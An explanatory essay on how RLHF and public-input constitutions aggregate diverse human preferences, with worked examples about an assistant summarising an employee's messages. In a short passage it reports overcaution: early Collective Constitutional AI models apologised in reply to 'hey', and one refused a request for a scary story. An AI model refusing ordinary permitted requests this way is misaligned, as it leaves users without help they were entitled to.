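*probability that a rater picks A over B = exp(r(A)) ÷ (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))*

A response has a 50% chance of being preferred when the two scores are equal, 73% when it leads by 1, and 88% when it leads by 2. This is a random utility model like the food charity's, with a slightly different assumption about errors, and training fits the scores in the same way. But the charity fitted a separate model to each person and combined the models' predictions by a vote, whereas a single model is fitted here to everybody's choices, as if one person had made them all. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of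 AI Alignment*, call this person a "mythical" user.

### Who the raters are

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers and companies have mostly recruited raters through online labour platforms and contractors, such as Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Scale AI. Developers do not always want the raters' own opinions. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes OpenAI's researchers on a model they trained in 2022: "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". The researchers wrote the raters' instructions, answered raters' questions in a chat room, and used 75% agreement with their own judgements as a soft cut-off when choosing raters.

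The workers, employers and customers whom an assistant affects are seldom among its raters, because the developer trains one general model to sell to thousands of organisations and doesn't know during training which workplaces will use it. A rater may well have another job, but she rates a stranger's request under the developer's guidelines and has no stake in the result.

### A request for an employee's messages

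Suppose a manager asks an assistant to summarise an employee's messages. It could give a full summary, give an anonymised one that leaves out names and personal matters, or refuse. The raters in this invented example are divided:

| Share of raters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Full | Anonymised | Refusal |
| 40% | Anonymised | Refusal | Full |

A majority of raters prefers the full summary to each alternative. But if raters compare all three pairs equally often, the reward model gives the anonymised summary the highest score. The anonymised summary beats the full summary 40% of the time and a refusal 100% of the time, for an average win rate of 70%. The full summary beats each alternative 60% of the time, and a refusal has an average win rate of 20%.

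Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these choices gives scores of about 1.55 for the anonymised summary, 1.24 for the full one and 0 for a refusal. The table compares the raters' choices with the formula's predictions.

| Choice | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| Full over anonymised | 60% | 42% |
| Full over refusal | 60% | 78% |
| Anonymised over refusal | 100% | 82% |

No set of three scores can reproduce all three percentages, so every prediction is wrong, and the first has the wrong winner. But each answer's predicted average win rate is right. The full summary's predicted win rates of 42% and 78%, for example, average 60%, its actual average. The averages always match at the best fit, since otherwise raising or lowering an answer's score would improve the predictions. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the scores rank the answers by their actual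 average win rates.

That order is the Borda order. With 100 raters, the three answers would get 140, 120 and 40 Borda points, which are their average win rates multiplied by 200. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that the two orders match for raters with differing preferences. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. The mathematics is much older, and Halpern and colleagues trace it to Ernst Zermelo's work on ranking players in tournaments.

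Step 4 can turn the small lead into a large one. In the ideal case, the assistant's new probability of giving an answer is proportional to *old probability × exp(k × score)*, where k sets how strongly the training favours high-scoring answers. Suppose the model originally gave the full summary 60% of the time, gave the anonymised one 10% of the time, and refused the other 30% of the time. After training with k = 1, it gives the anonymised summary about a sixth of the time, and with k = 10, nearly 80% of the time.

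Some people see the match with Borda as a merit. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda rewards widely acceptable answers, and here it picks the only answer that no rater puts last. An assistant that serves millions of people should perhaps avoid answers that 40% of them like least. The standard objection is that Borda favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

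### What a single score leaves out

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that an answer's Borda score is the average of its percentiles in each rater's own ranking. However much an answer would hurt someone, it can only come last in that person's ranking. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college applications. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Training on users' ratings teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out, which slightly helps most users but seriously harms those who need the money. Giving more weight to strong feelings would fix this case, but the researchers warn that catering to whoever feels most strongly can also be dangerous.

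Raters can also apply different criteria that the reward model does not distinguish. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a dataset from the AI developer Anthropic, in which half the comparisons concerned helpfulness and half harmlessness. They used requests written to trick an assistant and checked how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one.

| Training data and method | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
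|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score per answer | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, low end of a range of scores | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row shows their remedy. The reward model estimates a range of possible scores for each answer, and the developer uses the low end, so answers that divide the raters score poorly. In the messages example, this would lower the score of the full summary, which 40% of raters ranked last. It is unclear whether this is fair to the other 60%, since the method gives objectors more influence than supporters.

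### The same raters, a different winner

The anonymised summary wins because every rater prefers it to a refusal. This advantage shrinks if refusals are rare in the data. If the developer draws both answers in every comparison at random from the model's own output, the anonymised summary gets the top score only when refusals make up more than 20% of that output. A developer whose model refuses less often than that would end up with an assistant that gives managers the full summary, even though the raters' opinions are the same.

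Near-copies have a similar effect. If the model writes three versions of the full summary, two of the anonymised one and one refusal, refusals make up a sixth of the answers and the full summary wins. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that reduces an answer's weight as the number of similar answers grows. The correction is only as good as its measure of similarity, and someone has to decide, for example, whether a full summary with the surname removed is a version of the full summary or of the anonymised one.

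The ranking also depends on how the data is cleaned. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects collect several opinions on each pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice, treating the minority as noise. Training then ranks answers by how many of these majority contests they win, which is known as Copeland's method. The full summary wins both its contests, so it comes first. An employer comparing two assistants could not tell from the raters' views alone which one would protect its staff's messages.

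### When training overrides unanimous raters

A reward model must also score answers that nobody has rated, so it calculates scores from an answer's features instead of learning a separate score for each answer. Suppose a simple reward model uses one feature, the amount of personal detail, which is 0 for a refusal, 1 for the anonymised summary and 2 for the full one. In a linear model, the score is this number times a weight, so the anonymised summary, with the middle value, can never score highest. Training on the ratings above produces a positive weight, so the full summary scores highest.

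With more features, training can even reverse a preference that everyone shares. The next example adapts one from *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026). A single rater represents a unanimous group and cares five times as much about privacy as about detail. Privacy and detail are both measured as differences from a short summary.

| Answer | Detail | Privacy | Rater's score (weights 0.2 and 1) | Learned score (weights 1.00 and 0.004) |
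|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long summary | 1 | 0 | 0.200 | 1.00 |
| Short summary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short summary with one name removed | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.008 | −0.01 |

The rater prefers the short summary with one name removed to the plain short one, but the reward model ranks them in the opposite order. The example limits the model's weights by requiring their squares to add up to 1. Two of the three comparisons involve the long summary and depend almost entirely on detail. To predict those two confidently, training puts nearly all the available weight on detail, and the model gets the remaining comparison wrong. Weights in the same proportions as the rater's own would have ranked all three summaries correctly. Hollender and Kraiczy explain that when several raters disagree, their disagreement restricts the weights much as the limit does here.

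Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, were the first to prove that this can happen. They studied linear reward models with fixed features and a broad class of training formulas that includes Bradley–Terry. For some sets of raters and answers, every such formula violates the Pareto condition, meaning that it overrides a unanimous preference. These formulas can also fail to reproduce the majority's ranking, even when that ranking has no cycles and a linear model could express it. The paper proposes another rule, which fills the collective ranking from the top. For each place, the rule picks the answer with the most majority wins against other answers, choosing only among those that a linear model can put there without overriding a unanimous preference. The rule meets both axioms if a linear model can express every rater's own ranking.

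A more flexible reward model doesn't remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the Pareto condition can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for simple neural networks of any fixed width. Changing the data helps more. Linear training meets the Pareto condition if the comparisons cover every direction of difference between answers evenly and all the differences are the same size. The resulting model can still depart from the majority, but they doubt that following the majority is desirable here, because a shift from 49% to 51% support would then flip the model entirely from one group's view to the other's.

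These theorems use sets of answers built for the purpose, so they show that failures are possible but not how often they occur. Perfect agreement is also rare among large numbers of raters. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) provide the best evidence from actual ratings in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*. They add a correction to each answer's linear score and look for the smallest corrections that satisfy the axioms. In the one-feature example, raising the anonymised summary's score by slightly more than 1 puts it first.

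The corrections apply only to answers that people have rated, so an assistant in use has to rely on the linear part. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore choose weights that reduce the linear part's mistakes. On one real dataset, this produced 16% fewer violations of unanimous and majority preferences than Bradley–Terry training, a modest gain that left most of the violations in place.

### How much welfare can training lose?

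Ratings record which answer a person prefers but not by how much, so even a method that met the axioms could serve people badly on average. Gölz and colleagues measure the loss with a ratio named distortion:

*distortion = highest possible average utility ÷ average utility that the method achieves*

They look for the worst case, assuming that utilities run from 0 to 1, comparisons are unlimited, and each person chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry formula. A number s describes how decisive people are. When s is 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0.9 picks the first only 62% of the time.

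Raters' indecision is useful because it shows how strongly they prefer one option to another. Suppose 60% of raters value the full summary at 1 and the anonymised one at 0.9, while the other 40% value them at 0 and 1. The anonymised summary is much better on average, at 0.94 against 0.6, but the full summary wins 60% of comparisons if everyone always picks their favourite. If s is 5, the first group often picks the anonymised summary because its preference is slight, and the second group almost always picks it, so the anonymised summary wins 62% of comparisons.

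One comparison from each rater gives too little information for any method to guarantee a distortion below 1.08 if s is 1, 2.53 if s is 5, or 5 if s is 10. For large s, the limit is about s ÷ 2. The table compares two methods with this limit.

| | Standard training | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on how far the model may change | At least about s, and at most proportional to s² | About s ÷ 2 |
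| Model must stay close to its earlier behaviour | Grows at least exponentially with s, and has no limit for some ways of choosing pairs | About s ÷ 2 |

Nash learning doesn't use scores. It trains the assistant so that, against any rival, raters would on average prefer its answers at least half the time. If the raters' majorities formed a cycle like the bus company's, the assistant would give each of the three answers a third of the time. No method can have a better guarantee under these assumptions. But in the messages example, where each rater always makes the same choice, the assistant always gives the full summary, because a majority prefers it to each alternative. With the utilities above, the average utility is then 0.6, although 0.94 was possible.

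A cheaper improvement is to ask each rater for more comparisons. Halpern and colleagues point out that one comparison per person isn't enough to distinguish a population that doesn't care from one split evenly between strong opposing views. In some models, two per person are enough.

### Ratings that exaggerate

Siththaranjan and colleagues note that raters can gain by misreporting their preferences, because standard training behaves like a Borda count. The 60% who want the full summary can claim to prefer a refusal to the anonymised summary. If slightly more than a third of them do this, the anonymised summary's average win rate falls below 0.6 and the full summary wins. The minority can't counter this by misreporting, because they already rank the full summary last.

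Conitzer and colleagues note that when raters score answers with numbers, exaggerated scores affect the median less than the average, as with the hospital's waiting times. One proposal fits a reward model to each rater's choices and combines the models using medians. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines approximate strategy-proofness for such methods, meaning that raters can gain only a little by lying. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that stronger protection against lying tends to make the final model worse.

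Under some conditions, pooled training gives raters no reason to lie. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* considers choices between two answers and raters who always pick their favourite. If the assistant faces the same mix of questions in use as in training, its effect on each person is the same as if it answered every question the way a randomly chosen rater would. Lying would then only make a rater's favourite answers less frequent. This result depends on the assistant giving answers in proportion to their support. The incentive to lie can return when a developer makes the assistant strongly favour the top-scoring answer, as in step 4 with a large k.

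Paid raters who judge thousands of unrelated requests probably have little reason to manipulate the results, and carelessness is a more likely problem. Manipulation is a greater risk when an employer fine-tunes an assistant on its own staff's ratings, since managers and unions would both know what was at stake and could coordinate. It is also difficult to test for. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe tests that search for profitable lies in learned auctions, and warn that a weak search can make a system look safe when it isn't.

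### Effects on each person

Averages can hide people whom an assistant serves badly. *Algorithmic Impact* therefore estimates the utilities of 2,387 people who rated language-model answers, and compares each person's result with a coin toss between the two answers:

*welfare = average over all questions of: utility gained if the assistant gives the first answer instead of the second × (probability that it does − ½)*

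Some raters did worse under pooled training than with the coin toss. This was also true when the researchers maximised total welfare, and when they used a method in which nobody could gain by lying. They then set a floor below which no one's welfare could fall, by giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise end up below it. Average welfare dropped as the floor rose, and a small number of people with unusual preferences accounted for the decrease.

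Pooled training involves an unstated choice about how much harm to accept and for whom, and the calculation makes that choice explicit. It describes every answer with 15 features, which may miss what people care about. More importantly for workplaces, a floor protects only the people whose preferences are in the data. If a manager wants to read an employee's messages, the floor doesn't protect the employee unless she, or someone like her, is among the raters.

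### Should social choice guide the training?

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should decide openly whose feedback to collect, in what form, and how to combine it, rather than leave the aggregation rule to chance. The raters could be a representative sample of the people affected, selected in the same way as a citizens' assembly. Several raters would rank the same answers, and developers would combine the rankings with an explicit voting rule before training the reward model on them. Alternatively, developers could train a model to predict how different kinds of people would rate an answer, then combine the predictions for a representative population. Conitzer and colleagues expect fairer systems, fewer blind spots and wider acceptance.

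The proposal would at least let outsiders see and criticise the rule. But with a jury of seven for each request instead of a single rater, the same budget covers a seventh as many requests, so the reward model has to extrapolate more often.

One reply is that many ratings are not preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of evidence that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, or make one up on the spot. In their data, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether an answer was harmful for 18.6% of requests. If ratings don't reflect real views, changing the voting rule can't fix them. But the result doesn't show which verdicts were correct. Ghafouri and colleagues also treat inconsistency as a sign that a rater has no real view, while in the model of Gölz and colleagues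 it shows that a preference is weak. Removing inconsistent raters could therefore discard the evidence that a majority's preference is weak.

Another reply is that social choice theory becomes relevant only once raters have a right to be heard or stand in for people who do. If raters only carry out the developer's instructions, as at OpenAI in 2022, a rater who disagrees has made a mistake, and treating disagreement as noise is reasonable. Much rating work seems to fit this description, but an assistant that reflects its developer's judgement about employees' messages has a legitimacy problem that better statistics can't solve.

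*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role rather than aim to satisfy preferences, which it considers a poor representation of human values. On this view, the developer should ask what a trustworthy office assistant owes to the people whose messages it handles, much as one would ask about a personnel officer, and disclosure wouldn't be right just because a 60% majority preferred the full summary.

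This reply is the strongest for cases like the messages, where most raters have nothing to lose. It is weaker on matters of taste, such as how long a summary should be, where people's preferences are almost the only guide. Managers and employees will also disagree about what the role requires, so someone still has to combine their views, through either ratings or written principles.

### One assistant or several

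Conitzer and colleagues compare the problem to a group choosing a restaurant. If people disagree strongly, they can split up and eat in different places. Developers can do something similar by training a reward model for each group of raters, or by giving each user a personal mix of shared components, which they can learn from a handful of ratings. Here is what different designs would do with the manager's request:

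| Design | What the manager gets | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model, with all pairs compared equally often | The anonymised summary | One developer's choices about data settle the matter for every workplace |
| A shared model that copies a random rater | The full summary 60% of the time | A manager who asks three times has a 94% chance of getting it at least once |
| A shared model that lists several answers | Both summaries | The list reveals everything the anonymised version leaves out |
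| Separate models for managers and employees | Whatever managers prefer | Nobody consults the employees' model |
| One model per workplace | Depends on who rates there | Ratings are few, and the employer probably chooses the raters |

Separate models work well for differences in preference that affect only the user, such as whether answers are blunt or polite. Even then, Halpern and colleagues mention a risk that personal models will reinforce what people already believe.

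The messages are a different kind of case because the manager asks the question and the employee bears the consequences. Fitting the model more closely to the manager's preferences makes this conflict worse. The same is true when a manager asks for a harsh appraisal of someone's work or wants to know what an employee has asked the assistant. The last request is especially awkward when both use the same assistant, since an employee who suspects that it passes on her questions will stop asking it about grievances or sick leave. A workplace model could apply one policy to both of them, but its raters would have to include employees who felt free to disagree with their manager.

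A floor on each person's welfare is of limited help if the policy covers only message summaries. When a manager and an employee want opposite answers, any assistant that does better than a coin toss for one does worse for the other. Both can do better than a coin toss when the policy covers several kinds of request. Suppose the manager values a full summary 1 point more than an anonymised one, while the employee values it 4 points less. Suppose also that the manager values a draft roster that puts staffing needs first 4 points more than one built around the employee's requests, while the employee values it 1 point less.

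If the two kinds of request are equally common, an assistant that always anonymises the messages and always puts staffing first leaves each party better off by an average of 0.75 points per request than deciding each request by coin toss. The parties would have to negotiate this exchange, because pooled ratings of separate answers give them no way to propose it.

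## Rules for AI written with input from the public

Developers can ask people which rules an assistant should follow, something raters don't state when they compare finished answers. Anthropic already trained Claude on a constitution, a list of principles written by its own employees. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit group, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) write that, to their knowledge, the resulting model was the first trained on principles gathered from the public.

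### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population in age, gender, income and region, though it could not match them by race. The researchers admitted only people who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilot runs without this filter had produced a lot of nonsense. The participants were therefore probably more interested in AI than most people. The researchers expected the filter to cause little bias because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it, but having heard of ChatGPT is a much weaker test than having talked about generative AI in the past month.

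Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples. Participants cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The Collective Intelligence Project then cut these to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and requests that this kind of training could not fulfil, such as having the AI report illegal activity.

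Polis sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted, one nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers scored each statement with this formula:

*score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees*

Here are two invented statements:

| | Group A (65% of participants) | Group B (35%) | Everyone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 100% | 65% | 88% | 0.65 |
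| Statement 2 | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |

Statement 1 has more support overall, but statement 2 scores higher because both groups like it. As with the product of drivers' incomes, one low figure pulls the whole score down. The smaller group also counts as much as the larger one.

The researchers took statements from the top of the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, which put the cut-off at a score of 0.723. They chose 95 because Anthropic's own constitution had that many, and they knew training worked with a document of that length. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The finished constitution had 75 principles.

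*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. The test was stricter than that, since a statement needed the agreement of at least 72.3% of each group. But the test protects only minorities large enough for Polis to identify as a group. Suppose 50 participants who are monitored by their employers reject a statement that everyone else accepts. Even if all 50 belong to the smaller group, they make up only about 14% of it, so the statement scores 0.86 and still passes.

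The method also drops questions that divide people. The researchers had supplied two example statements, one that the AI should put the common good above individual rights and another that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither won enough support across the two groups to be included. Arguments about workplace monitoring often involve this choice, and the constitution gives no guidance on it.

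### What changed in the model

Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, uses a language model to do part of the human raters' job. The model compares two answers and picks the one that better fits a given principle. A reward model learns from these choices, and training then continues much as it does with human ratings. The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. Both models still learned helpfulness from human ratings, so the public's principles applied to only part of the training.

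| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and reasoning | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness (points from paired comparisons) | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness (points from paired comparisons) | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

A gap of 22 points means raters would judge Anthropic's version more harmless about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues call this gap only just statistically significant, while Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), the company's first account of the project, reported no significant difference. The clearest improvement was in stereotyping, where the public's model showed less bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. The drop was especially large for disability, perhaps because the public's constitution includes a principle favoring answers that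 suit people with disabilities.

The public's model gave answers to survey questions that were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans at every point on the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined more often to give an opinion, which fits the participants' emphasis on impartiality. People may want an assistant to stay out of arguments even when they take sides themselves.

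Nobody measured how closely either model followed its constitution. In one example, the public's model may have followed a principle too literally. It declined a user's request for a very scary story about death, apparently because its constitution favours the "least scary" response.

Conflicts between principles are a more serious problem. Under the public's constitution, the model should be as helpful to the user as possible and invade privacy as little as possible. If a manager wants a summary of an employee's messages, these principles support different answers, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model. When training uses every principle equally often, a value gains weight each time another principle mentions it. Seven of the 75 principles mention honesty, truth or facts, and only one mentions privacy. The researchers had merged similar statements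 to avoid this accidental weighting, but they did not merge all of them.

The engineers also decided how much influence the data on harmlessness would have, a setting no participant knew about. Early versions of both models were so cautious that they could answer "hey" with an apology for harmful responses. Anthropic fixed this by giving the harmlessness data less influence, and found that the setting mattered much more than it had expected.

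None of the public's principles mentions employers, workers or jobs, though Anthropic's own constitution had already included respect for people's rights to work and to rest. According to the Claude 3 model card, published in 2024, the public project led to one addition to Claude's constitution, a principle on respect for disability rights.

### Later exercises

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge examples instead of rules. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 requests and explained their choices. A language model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time, and the disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. OpenAI had earlier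 trained the ranking model on human preference data, so it is hard to say how much of this agreement reflects support for the rules.

These participants had less power than Anthropic's, whose votes decided which statements entered the experimental constitution. OpenAI's researchers and a language model turned the disagreements into proposals, and internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The reviewers had a fair reason to be cautious, since participants had judged single answers without considering risks such as large-scale political manipulation. But OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

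*The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) describes four tiers of public involvement. In the second-lowest, a company takes in some feedback but keeps control. Both projects belong in this tier. Anthropic's project gave people more say over the text, but the company decided what to do with the model.

In 2026 California asked its residents about AI at work. According to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026), anyone could answer questions about AI in their job and suggest what the state should do, after which a smaller group that reflected the state's workforce would discuss the ideas. The state drew this group from people who had already volunteered, which can correct the mix of occupations but not the difference between people who volunteer and people who don't. Engaged California's *What we heard*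 puts the number of participants at more than 2,700. Government Technology reports that a team of state researchers, data scientists and analysts was assigned to draw insights from the project for a public report, so the team's judgement partly replaces a voting rule in combining participants' views.

*Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes with the most support: holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use. None is specific to work, although the questionnaire was. California passed laws on workplace AI that year, but the published report came too late to influence them. On 30 September, about two weeks before the report appeared, Governor Newsom signed limits on how AI may be used to dismiss, overrule or monitor workers. *On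 AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) describes the limits as a response to organised labour.

### When majorities contradict themselves

OpenAI's participants also wrote and rated criteria for a good answer, which Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) later published in *CoVal*. One request came from a manager who thought women were too emotional for leadership and wanted to avoid hiring them without getting sued. The criteria with positive average ratings included stating a clear moral objection and keeping a neutral, non-judgmental tone, which seem hard to combine in one answer. Some criteria had only one rater, so these ratings may not reflect majority views. Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter list for each request, keeping up to four highly rated criteria that were compatible with each other, and left out both of these. The researchers say the short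 lists often reflect the dominant views among participants.

Votes on separate statements can contradict each other even if every voter is consistent. Suppose the bus company asks three panels whether it may track individual drivers without their consent. All three agree that it may do so only if tracking improves safety and the gain justifies acting without consent.

| Panel | Does tracking improve safety? | Would the gain justify tracking without consent? | Should the company allow it? |
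|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | Yes | No | No |
| Employer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Majorities accept both premises but reject the conclusion that follows from them. Legal scholars first noticed this pattern in courts with several judges, and the philosopher Philip Pettit named the general problem the discursive dilemma.

In 2002 Pettit and the political theorist Christian List proved that other voting rules can't avoid it either. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who judge two premises, the combination of both, and the negations of these statements. No rule meets all of these conditions:

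- *Unrestricted judgements*: the rule gives a result for every combination of consistent individual judgements.
- *A complete and consistent result*: the group accepts either each statement or its negation, and never contradicts itself.
- *Equal voters*: exchanging two people's judgements does not change the result.
- *The same test for every statement*: the result for a statement depends only on how people judge that statement, and in the same way for all statements.

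The table is enough to prove it for three panels. By the last two conditions, whether the group accepts a statement can depend only on how many panels accept it. If two are enough, the group accepts both premises and so must allow tracking. But two panels also accept "the company should not allow it", so the group must accept that too. If two are not enough, the group rejects both premises and also rejects "the company should not allow it", so it must allow tracking while rejecting both reasons for it.

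The usual solution is to drop the last condition and give some statements priority. The company could hold votes on the premises and accept the conclusion that follows, which would allow tracking, or it could hold a vote on the conclusion alone, which would not.

Voting on premises produces a decision with published reasons, which people can check against later decisions. But the company then goes ahead with tracking even though two of the three panels oppose it. The workers could also block tracking by denying that it improves safety, although they believe that it does. A yes-or-no vote on the conclusion gives nobody a reason to lie, but it hides why people voted as they did. The workers object to the lack of consent, while the public panel doubts the evidence and might change its mind after a successful trial. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar criticism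 of preferences in general, that they record what people rank higher but not why.

The two procedures also lead to different mistakes. Suppose each premise has a right answer, and each panel independently has a 70% chance of finding it. The table shows how often each procedure allows tracking.

| The facts | Vote on premises | Vote on conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Both premises are true | 61% | 49% |
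| Only one is true | 17% | 11% |
| Neither is true | 5% | 2% |

Panels that vote on the premises are more likely to approve justified tracking than panels that vote on the conclusion, but they are also more likely to approve unjustified tracking. Someone who thinks that wrongly monitoring drivers is worse than missing a safety gain therefore has a reason to prefer voting on the conclusion. However, whether safety justifies tracking without consent is a value judgement that may have no right answer. The company would do better to settle the factual premise with a trial and ask the panels only about the value judgement.

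A high threshold can also prevent inconsistency, and Anthropic's project in effect had one. At least 72.3% of participants agreed with each selected statement, leaving at most 27.7% who did not. For any three statements, at least 16.9% of people must then have accepted all three, and if those people were consistent, the statements are too. (This assumes that the votes on each statement were representative, since nobody voted on everything.) The guarantee does not extend to four statements, because four times 27.7% is more than 100%. It also excludes only logical contradictions, so principles such as helpfulness and privacy can still conflict in particular cases. A high threshold can leave questions undecided. If the bus company required 72.3% agreement, none of the three statements in the example would pass, and neither would their negations.

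### Does discussion help?

Anthropic described its project as online deliberation, but participants could only vote on each other's statements, not reply to them. Huang and colleagues suggest that discussion could produce more considered views. Discussion could also resolve the bus company's dilemma. If the public panel heard the evidence and came to accept that tracking improves safety, it would support tracking, and the majority's views would be consistent. The drivers would then lose, so whoever selects the evidence has a lot of influence over the result.

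Discussion may also make majority cycles less likely. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean used data from Deliberative Polls, events at which a random sample of people read balanced briefings, talk in moderated small groups and question experts. They measured the largest share of participants whose rankings were single-peaked along one shared line, and found that this share tended to rise after discussion. The increase was larger on less familiar issues and among people who seemed to have learned more. Participants came closer to agreeing on what the choice was about, which is enough to make a cycle less likely, even though they did not generally come to agree on the best option.

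This is encouraging for workplace AI, since many people have never thought about how a scheduling or monitoring tool should work. But the participants in these polls were strangers with no power over each other, whereas a driver who argues with her manager about tracking has to work for him the next day. A shared line can also leave out someone's main concern. If the discussion settles on whether to have more or less monitoring, a driver who cares mostly about who can see the data may find that no option addresses that concern.

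Discussion takes time, which limits how many people can take part. A German state's citizens' assembly on AI met on eight days between April and June 2026, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot* (2026). A similar Swiss project surveyed 734 people, but only 40 randomly selected citizens took part in its discussions, as EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* reports.

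Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a language model could make the process faster. Their study, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), involved 5,734 people in Britain, mostly in small groups. Each member wrote an opinion on a political question, and the AI drafted several statements of the group's common ground. As at the food charity, a model then predicted how each member would rank the options. The predicted rankings were combined with a voting rule that picks the Condorcet winner if there is one. Members criticised the winning draft, and the AI revised it.

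Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. Results were similar in an online assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population.

The 56% is a modest lead, and the human mediators were ordinary participants, so it is weak evidence of how the AI would compare with a professional. The system also doesn't check facts, which matters if people disagree about whether tracking prevents accidents. People can agree on a statement and still disagree on a decision. Everyone at the bus company could endorse "monitoring should improve safety and respect drivers' privacy" but disagree about whether to install the trackers. In a workplace, people would also want to know who runs the mediator and who can read the opinions they type into it.

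### Which members of the public have a claim?

Mushkani and colleagues argue that everyone whose life an AI system affects should be able to help shape it, because in a democracy people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Taken literally, this principle gives almost everyone a say in almost everything, since even a cheaper bus service slightly affects every taxpayer in the city. The case for giving someone a say seems stronger when they have more at stake and when they can't easily avoid the system.

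Hospital patients have a strong claim to a say because short staffing can kill them and few can choose another hospital in an emergency. That claim covers how many nurses a ward must have, but hardly which nurse works at Christmas. Customers of a delivery app can usually switch to a competitor, so their claim is weaker, unless the competitors all use the same system. Taxpayers have a claim to a say in how a public hospital spends their money, which they normally exercise through elected representatives. Paying tax doesn't by itself give them a say in a private firm's tools.

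People who lose their jobs to an AI system may have the strongest claim to be consulted about it, but they are easy to leave out. A staff survey does not reach people the employer has already dismissed, just as a ride-hailing platform's records omit drivers who have quit. An employer that wants their views has to ask before it installs the system, when nobody knows for certain who will lose their job. Applicants the employer would have hired without the system are even harder to find.

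A large public can easily outvote the workers who bear most of the burden. Suppose a city with 100,000 voters, including 500 bus drivers, votes on whether to track drivers individually, and every driver opposes it. Tracking still passes if more than about 50.3% of the other voters favour it. Many of those voters may barely care, but a vote doesn't record that. A process like Anthropic's wouldn't protect the drivers either, because half a percent of the participants would never form a group of their own.

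The organisers could instead define the groups by role and apply the same formula to drivers, managers and passengers. If only 20% of drivers accepted a rule, its score could not exceed 0.20, whatever everyone else thought. This comes close to giving each group a veto, which tends to favour the status quo. The result would also depend heavily on how the groups were defined, since "transport staff" might include so many office workers that the drivers' views would again barely affect the score.

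Another arrangement lets the public decide what the service must achieve and leaves the means to the people who work there. Voters might set a maximum rate of speeding, and the drivers and the company would choose between team-level monitoring, individual tracking and better timetables. This works only if more than one option can meet the standard. If only individual tracking can meet it, the public has in effect imposed tracking on the drivers, perhaps without anyone asking what they thought of it.

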